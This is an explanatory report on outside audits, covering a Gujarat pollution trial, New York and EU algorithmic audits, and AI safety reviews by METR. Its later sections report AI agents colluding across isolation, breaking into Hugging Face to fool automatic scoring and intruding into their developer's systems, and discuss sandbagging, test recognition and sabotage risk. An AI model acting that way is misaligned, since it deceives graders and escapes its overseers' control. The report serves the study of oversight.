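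The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
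- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories still under the old rules to compare the two groups.

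### Readings just under the limit

The clearest signs that auditors invented readings came from soot and dust in chimney smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. Back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An invented reading slightly below the limit keeps a factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

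Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how likely a reading reported as within the limit was to be true, assuming auditors never falsely reported a factory as over the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
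| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a clean reading hid a violation | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than from some factories happening to hire dishonest auditors.

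The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

Pollution itself fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, measured about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

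Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% above the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to punish the serious violations they revealed.

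The trial cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them, but reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would keep winning business despite the back-checks. Two years may also be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

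### From factories to AI developers

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. No law sets a numerical limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, and developers' own safety policies often describe their limits vaguely. Two competent teams can also get different results from the same model because one finds a better way to draw out what it can do. So a difference between an auditor's result and a back-checker's would not prove that the auditor was careless or dishonest.

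Still, parts of an AI audit could be checked in this way. A second team could tell from the logs whether a developer's monitoring was switched on during a test. OpenAI's was not switched on before the Hugging Face attack. Models are in one way easier to recheck than chimneys, because a developer can save an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, while smoke can't be measured again once it has dispersed. An overseer could start by back-checking factual claims and leave the harder judgements until evaluators agree on how to make them.

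The small number of auditors is a more immediate obstacle to random assignment. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw might send experts in deceptive AI behaviour to examine safeguards against biological weapons. Choosing at random among the two or three groups qualified for a task would at least stop the developer from picking the most lenient one.

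Developers are scarce too. An evaluator with six possible clients has a strong reason not to annoy any of them. Even Andersen, with thousands of clients, gave in to Enron. An AI auditor would also need months to learn how a developer works, so assigning it to the same developer for several years would make sense. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms in complex audits for this reason.

Moving the payment to a central pool would not fully solve the problem, because developers also control access to their future models, which evaluators may want even more than fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need this access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they are funded by charitable donations. In Gujarat, the auditor needed only to enter the factory and take a sample.

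Factories could also avoid the audit. Each year, about 30% of those under the new rules didn't submit the report the law required, and the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely to fail to do so. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would probably miss some of the companies that most needed an audit.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to auditee pays but do not recommend one, because the evidence is so limited.

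| Who pays | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, through a levy | The fee that funds the PCAOB | The industry may control the body that spends the money |
| Insurers | Credit ratings that investors pay for | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
| A regulator's pool | The trial in Gujarat | Politicians can weaken the regulator |

A levy could be small. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic alone would have paid $17 million for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 million annualized. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding was £66 million. Deciding who chooses the auditors would be harder. If the developers ran the body that collected the levy, they would still choose their own auditors, but as a group. The PCAOB's fee shows that a compulsory charge can fund inspections, but it doesn't test levy-funded audits, because the companies that pay it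 still hire their own auditors.

Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because an insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money if it underestimates the danger. The best evidence for this kind of arrangement comes from credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency paid by the borrowers it rated with another paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake with the borrower. This fits the idea that payment affects judgement, but investors who buy a rating are not insurers, and a credit rating is a much simpler product than a safety audit.

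An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy's limit. If it covers a developer for up to $1 billion, a $200 billion disaster costs it no more than a $2 billion one. It might also keep a bad report secret and simply charge the developer more. Business customers could pay for audits instead, but each would be tempted to wait for another to buy the report, and they would care mostly about risks to themselves.

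The regulator's pool has the strongest evidence, but it comes from one trial of a much easier kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the pool cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves and picked the auditors at random. In a permanent scheme, officials would have to do both every year while the companies lobbied them.

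A developer could adopt parts of this without a law. It could pay several years' fees in advance into an account it does not control, let an outside body pick the auditor, and sign a contract guaranteeing access to its models before it knows who the auditor will be. It would then have much less leverage over the auditor, although it could still decline to renew the arrangement.

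## Audits required by law: hiring software in New York City and online platforms in the EU

New York City and the EU have both required outside audits of algorithmic systems since 2023, and researchers have studied the results. In New York, employers could often avoid an audit by deciding that the law did not apply to them. Online platforms in the EU had less freedom to exempt themselves, but their auditors often had no clear standard to apply.

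### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for a job or promotion. An employer in the city may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year.

The main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool moves forward, called the selection rate, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. Here is an invented example:

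| Group | Applied | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 66 | 44% | 0.88 |

US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In the example, the tool's ratio would fall below 0.8 if fewer than 60 women moved forward. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

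The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its requirements in a list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors, and employers hire their own.

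The employer must post a summary of the audit online, with the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection rates and impact ratios for each group. It does not have to act on the results. A company whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.3 could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that number, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

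For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

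The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same software. One bases 40% of its decision on the score and 60% on an interview, while the other bases 60% on the score and 40% on an interview. Only the second needs an audit, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

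Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have an audit that it has chosen not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used these tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for New York jobs, so the law affected its behaviour without producing an audit.

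The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, if not most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors might exaggerate how biased the tools are, since they sell the tests, but they gain little from admitting that their reports go unpublished.

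An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. That risk may have grown under state law. In December 2025 New York amended its human rights law to say explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal agencies, by contrast, now give such cases low priority.

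### What a published audit can leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%, and the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so this result is compatible with only nine of those 386 ratios being low.

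A bigger problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and none moved forward, the women's selection rate would be 33% instead of 44%, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.88 to 0.66. If they were all women and all moved forward, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

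Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the calculation rests on an extreme assumption, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports relied on "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when there are too few records for a statistically significant result, and the city has set no requirements for the test data itself. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so an audit that uses them would find little bias in any tool.

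Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies. An employer using the software for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. But employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that treats groups similarly at one cut-off may not do so at another.

Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could use this freedom to do more than the minimum or to please the client, and the law gives the client no reason to prefer a careful auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

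### An agency that rarely found fault

The city's enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants seldom know what software an employer used or how much it affected the decision. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, in which the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

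The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It has since gained a larger budget, more technical staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms sell such advice, which gives them some incentive to predict a crackdown. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a policy statement on AI enforcement from three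 city agencies, but the new rules and proposals it describes deal with subscriptions, pricing and customer-service chatbots rather than hiring.

### How the EU audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must, for example, handle reports of illegal content and reduce risks to children and elections. Companies count their own users, but a user threshold is harder to dispute than New York's test, which depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

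Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend specific fixes and a timetable for them, according to the provisions quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

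Accounting firms have done much of the auditing of online platforms in the EU. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) cites EY's audits of nine services, including Facebook, YouTube, Google Search and Apple's App Store. Nineteen services had to publish an audit in the first round, so EY audited nearly half of them.

KPMG, which also sells such audits, compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

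| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Negative opinion overall | 84% | 83% |
| Judgements on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have been in the 2025 group, but neither had published an audit by that December.

Most of the platforms received a bad overall opinion even though they hired and paid their auditors, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial. This is some evidence that auditors paid by the companies they audit do not always give favorable opinions. But a negative overall opinion does little harm to a platform when nearly all its competitors have one too, and failing a single obligation seems to have been enough to receive one. A service with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each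 would have a 95% chance of failing at least one, so readers learn much more from the judgements on individual obligations.

Wikipedia was the only service without a negative judgement in 2024, but it had the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one judgement for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that judgement once for every obligation in the article, so a single failure could appear several times. Some of Wikipedia's apparent decline may therefore come from KPMG's counting method.

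### Benchmarks that platforms wrote themselves

When a platform decides what to do about content a user has reported, it must promptly tell the user and explain how to challenge the decision. This duty is fairly easy to check, and in 2025 auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of their reports, more than for any other duty.

The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" are much vaguer. For instance, an auditor has to decide whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health, but the law sets no numerical standard for this. Auditors tended to conclude "positive with comments", which KPMG attributes to the broad and subjective interpretation of these duties.

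Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* welcomed the first reports as the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms so far. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised auditors for leaving gaps and for their apparent reluctance to interpret the law or properly assess systemic risks, especially those from content recommendation systems. It also found compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

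A platform that writes its own benchmark can pass an honest audit without doing much. If it defines a "prompt" response as one within 30 days, the auditor can confirm that it answered on day 29 and report that it met the benchmark. An auditor who thinks 30 days is too long has to interpret the law against the wishes of a paying client, and may get it wrong. Accountants are trained to compare a company's conduct with a written standard, which helps explain why they hesitated to create one.

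The reports also differed in how much the auditors trusted the companies. An auditor can test a platform's controls by checking that it has a sensible procedure and follows it, or can test the results directly, for example by sampling user complaints and seeing what happened to each. Testing controls is cheaper but depends more on the company's own procedures and records. KPMG found that some reports did not consistently state which method the auditor had used. For Zalando, an online fashion shop, the auditors never considered the controls good enough to base an opinion on them alone.

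These audits were supposed to reduce dependence on platforms' data about themselves. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a study of the reports from the first 19 services, Zornetta (2026) explains that people had long doubted whether this data was reliable and had called for somebody to verify it.

### Clean opinions and later findings

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, has sometimes been harsher than the auditors. In the 2025 round, no auditor gave a negative opinion on a platform's duty to let researchers use its data. Yet in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaching this duty, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failing. Some auditors had tested little or held back because of open investigations, as KPMG notes, so the absence of negative opinions does not mean they approved of every platform.

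X's audit comes closest to directly contradicting the Commission's findings. The auditor gave a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many open investigations into the company, but it gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation. The Commission's fine also covered X's misleading blue check marks and its poor archive of advertisements. The audit and the Commission's decision do not cover exactly the same period, but a reader of the individual opinions would not have expected a fine on three counts.

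The largest fine is more consistent with the audit results. The Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, and DSA fines totaled €870 million by the end of August, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. AliExpress was among the 19 services that received a negative overall audit opinion in 2025.

Auditors disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating a platform. X's auditor treated the investigations as a reason for a negative opinion, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram declined to give an overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received the only fully positive opinion, although the Commission had been investigating since May 2025 whether it protected children.

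When auditors wait for the Commission before judging the hardest questions, they partly defeat the purpose of the audits. Under the EU's regulation on how to conduct the audits, published on EUR-Lex, auditors are expected to assess compliance early and inform the regulators. If they wait, the Commission learns the least about the questions it most needs help with. The auditors' caution was understandable, because the Commission can demand documents that a platform may have kept from its auditor. An auditor could therefore issue a clean opinion shortly before the Commission fines the platform.

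The EU's regulator, the European Commission, at least conducts its own investigations and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, three of which it had concluded. New York's agency had similar reports but missed most of what was wrong with them.

### ChatGPT comes under the duty

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot required to have a yearly audit under the DSA. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, over three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*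 reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that designation brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties fall on its search function, and that the Commission will have to settle many of the open questions through its supervision. In a single conversation, ChatGPT might search the web for one answer and write the next from what it learned in training. If OpenAI is allowed to decide what counts as search, it will have some of the freedom that New York gave to employers.

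The dangers the audit will cover also differ from those that most worry critics of frontier developers. The DSA covers illegal content and risks to children, mental health, elections, public security and fundamental rights. An auditor could conclude that OpenAI handles all of these well without asking whether it monitors its agents during internal tests.

The first 19 services published their audits about 19 months after the Commission designated them. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish the first audit of ChatGPT around the end of March 2028. Until then, probably only OpenAI and the Commission will read the results.

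## Outside reviews of risk reports and incidents

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested finished models through much the same interface as paying customers. In 2025 METR began reviewing Anthropic's written case that its models were safe, and in 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. Both companies invited METR to do this work and set many of the terms.

### Kinds of access

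With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to a model and read the answers but can't see how the model produced them. This works well for proving that a model can do something dangerous, because one working example is enough. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have asked badly, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The model might also have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

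A company can make black-box access to a model much more useful without exposing its internals. It can switch off the filters, supply versions from different stages of training, and show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. If the model writes there that it is probably being tested, the evaluator has a reason to distrust its good behaviour. But the chain of thought doesn't necessarily include everything that affects the answer.

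White-box access includes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the calculations it performs as it runs. An evaluator can train a copy to bring out a hidden ability, or look for internal signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Researchers still understand only part of what these numbers mean, and anyone who holds the weights could leak them. Grey-box access is a compromise in which the evaluator sees some of the internals, perhaps through tools the company runs. Definitions of these categories vary.

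An evaluator needs documents and interviews to check whether staff followed the safety policy, because even complete access to the model would not show this. Documents record what the company tested and who approved a release, but the people who wrote them may have wanted the release to go ahead. Staff can explain what happens in practice, if they know and are willing to say.

Brundage and colleagues call a finding an "abstraction error" when it is right about the part an auditor examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might test the public chatbot thoroughly while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than ordinary users, and that grey-box and white-box access remained rare.

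### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) state how much an auditor took on trust, and each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
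| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

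Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, reads the documents the company supplies and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. After three weeks, it might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor could easily miss an ability that takes more skill to draw out, or a model that the company did not mention.

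An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also compares the release records with what staff say in interviews. It might conclude that the company's test results were reproducible and that staff followed the release procedure for one model. Such an audit should catch sloppy work and results the company picked because they looked good, but not problems in areas the auditor did not sample or a secret training run.

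At AAL-3, several auditors monitor the company continuously, study its models' internals and review major decisions as executives make them. They also account for the company's computing power so they can conclude that it ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size. That conclusion still depends on working monitoring tools and at least one honest, competent auditor. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audits.

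AAL-4 is for readers who think the company may be cheating and has ample resources to do so. Auditors would test hardware for tampering, make unannounced visits and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computers. They could tell whether a company had kept to agreed limits on dangerous training even if it tried to hide violations, though a completely new method of evasion might still get past them. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and suggest that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need checks this strong.

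Audits at the lower two levels can find errors but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. When someone makes a mistake in a safety document, the correct figure is usually in a log or an email where an auditor can find it, but someone hiding a training run will also withhold the log. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a clean AAL-2 report is of little use to a reader who suspects deception.

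Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, though several of the co-authors are METR employees. Some other industries would not call work at this level an audit.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, would contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly undermine safety research or poison the data used to train its successor. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible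 future duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy and asked METR for a public review.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work ran from 20 August to publication on 28 October. Anthropic supplied the full report, a draft review by its own staff, samples from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about tests on an early version of the model.

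METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that Anthropic had not seen it perform badly on purpose. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also contact other staff privately.

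METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, a single interview would have a 20% chance of revealing it, while ten would have an 89% chance.

METR did find one wrong answer by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic had indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a problem because a model that loses points for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but the report could have continued to rely on it if no outsider had asked.

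METR's draft review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final review lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some problems. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main remaining worry was that Opus 4 could have misaligned tendencies, and could have learned to recognise tests, without either showing in its written reasoning. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. It also had only Anthropic's statement that the company had received no relevant whistleblower reports from employees.

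### How METR judged the redactions

A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing paragraph hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. METR saw the report both with and without its redactions, so it could tell readers what kind of information was missing without revealing it. Anthropic asked METR to judge four things:

- what sort of material the company had removed, and how much
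- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether anything it removed affected METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions in the 2025 report were small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. METR found them reasonable but recommended that Anthropic at least summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The final report says that Anthropic shared an estimate with METR and gives some detail on the difference between two of the models.

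Anthropic went through the same process for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property, and METR mostly agreed, though one was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought it also concerned the company's operational security. METR added that Anthropic could publish some of the information from one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

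These criticisms are fairly minor, which suggests the redactions were not hiding anything terrible. But METR judged only what Anthropic had cut from the report. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the report. A company can keep a fact from readers without redacting anything if it never includes the fact in the report.

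Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. In a private answer, it told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

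### Agreement and disagreement in 2026

METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had two major objections. It said Anthropic had not studied in enough depth whether Opus 4.6 behaved well in tests because it recognised them. It also considered the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities very thin, since it came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR answered "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests.

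METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available before a release. If Anthropic had needed METR's opinion to decide whether to launch the model, METR would have had to be more doubtful.

The first review covered a version dated 11 February. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first, because it gives METR's view of the report as originally received. This is good practice, because readers can't judge how strong a company's unaided reasoning was if the company can fix its report after seeing the objections and publish only the more favorable review.

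In May, METR (2026) again published two versions of a review, this time of the section on the danger of models automating research and development in another Anthropic risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways anticipated in the second version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on evidence from the sabotage review, including Anthropic's private answers.

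METR's objections to the sabotage report are some evidence that a reviewer who depends on a company for access will still criticise it in public. The criticism did little harm to Anthropic, though, because METR accepted the report's main conclusion and Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks. Telling a company that a model worth billions of dollars is unsafe to release would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

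### Biological risks and the trust's power to order a review

SecureBio, which works on biological threats, has done a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. Under the approach it describes, a reviewer sees all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, asks follow-up questions and then publishes its own view of the risk. SecureBio was already testing models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It follows published principles for such work, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

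Reviewing the company's evidence is especially useful in biology because a few specialists' opinions can decide the result. A second test of the model would not show whether those specialists disagreed or had enough time. But the practice is not yet routine. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version to check for some other dangers.

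Anthropic has since written outside review into its rules. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes provisions on selecting reviewers and on their timing and access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not asked for one when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August 2026 report. This power could partly make up for the trustees' limited right to information. They could use it easily, without needing to win a fourth vote on Anthropic's board.

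### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, investigated the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They agreed the terms of the investigation with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work and published a joint account on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the same findings in a post on Redwood's website, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

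According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

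#### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

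This correction affects what OpenAI should do. Locking up the answers would stop an agent from copying them, but it would do much less to stop hundreds of agents from cooperating to deceive whoever grades their work.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's public products would never have encountered it. This is a clear example of an abstraction error and a good reason to let auditors examine internal models.

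#### What they could not check

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. It also left out the agents' unauthorised communication during training since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

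The investigation explains the agents' reasoning far better than OpenAI's. It does not explain why staff resumed testing after agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's wider investigation, which METR did not assess.

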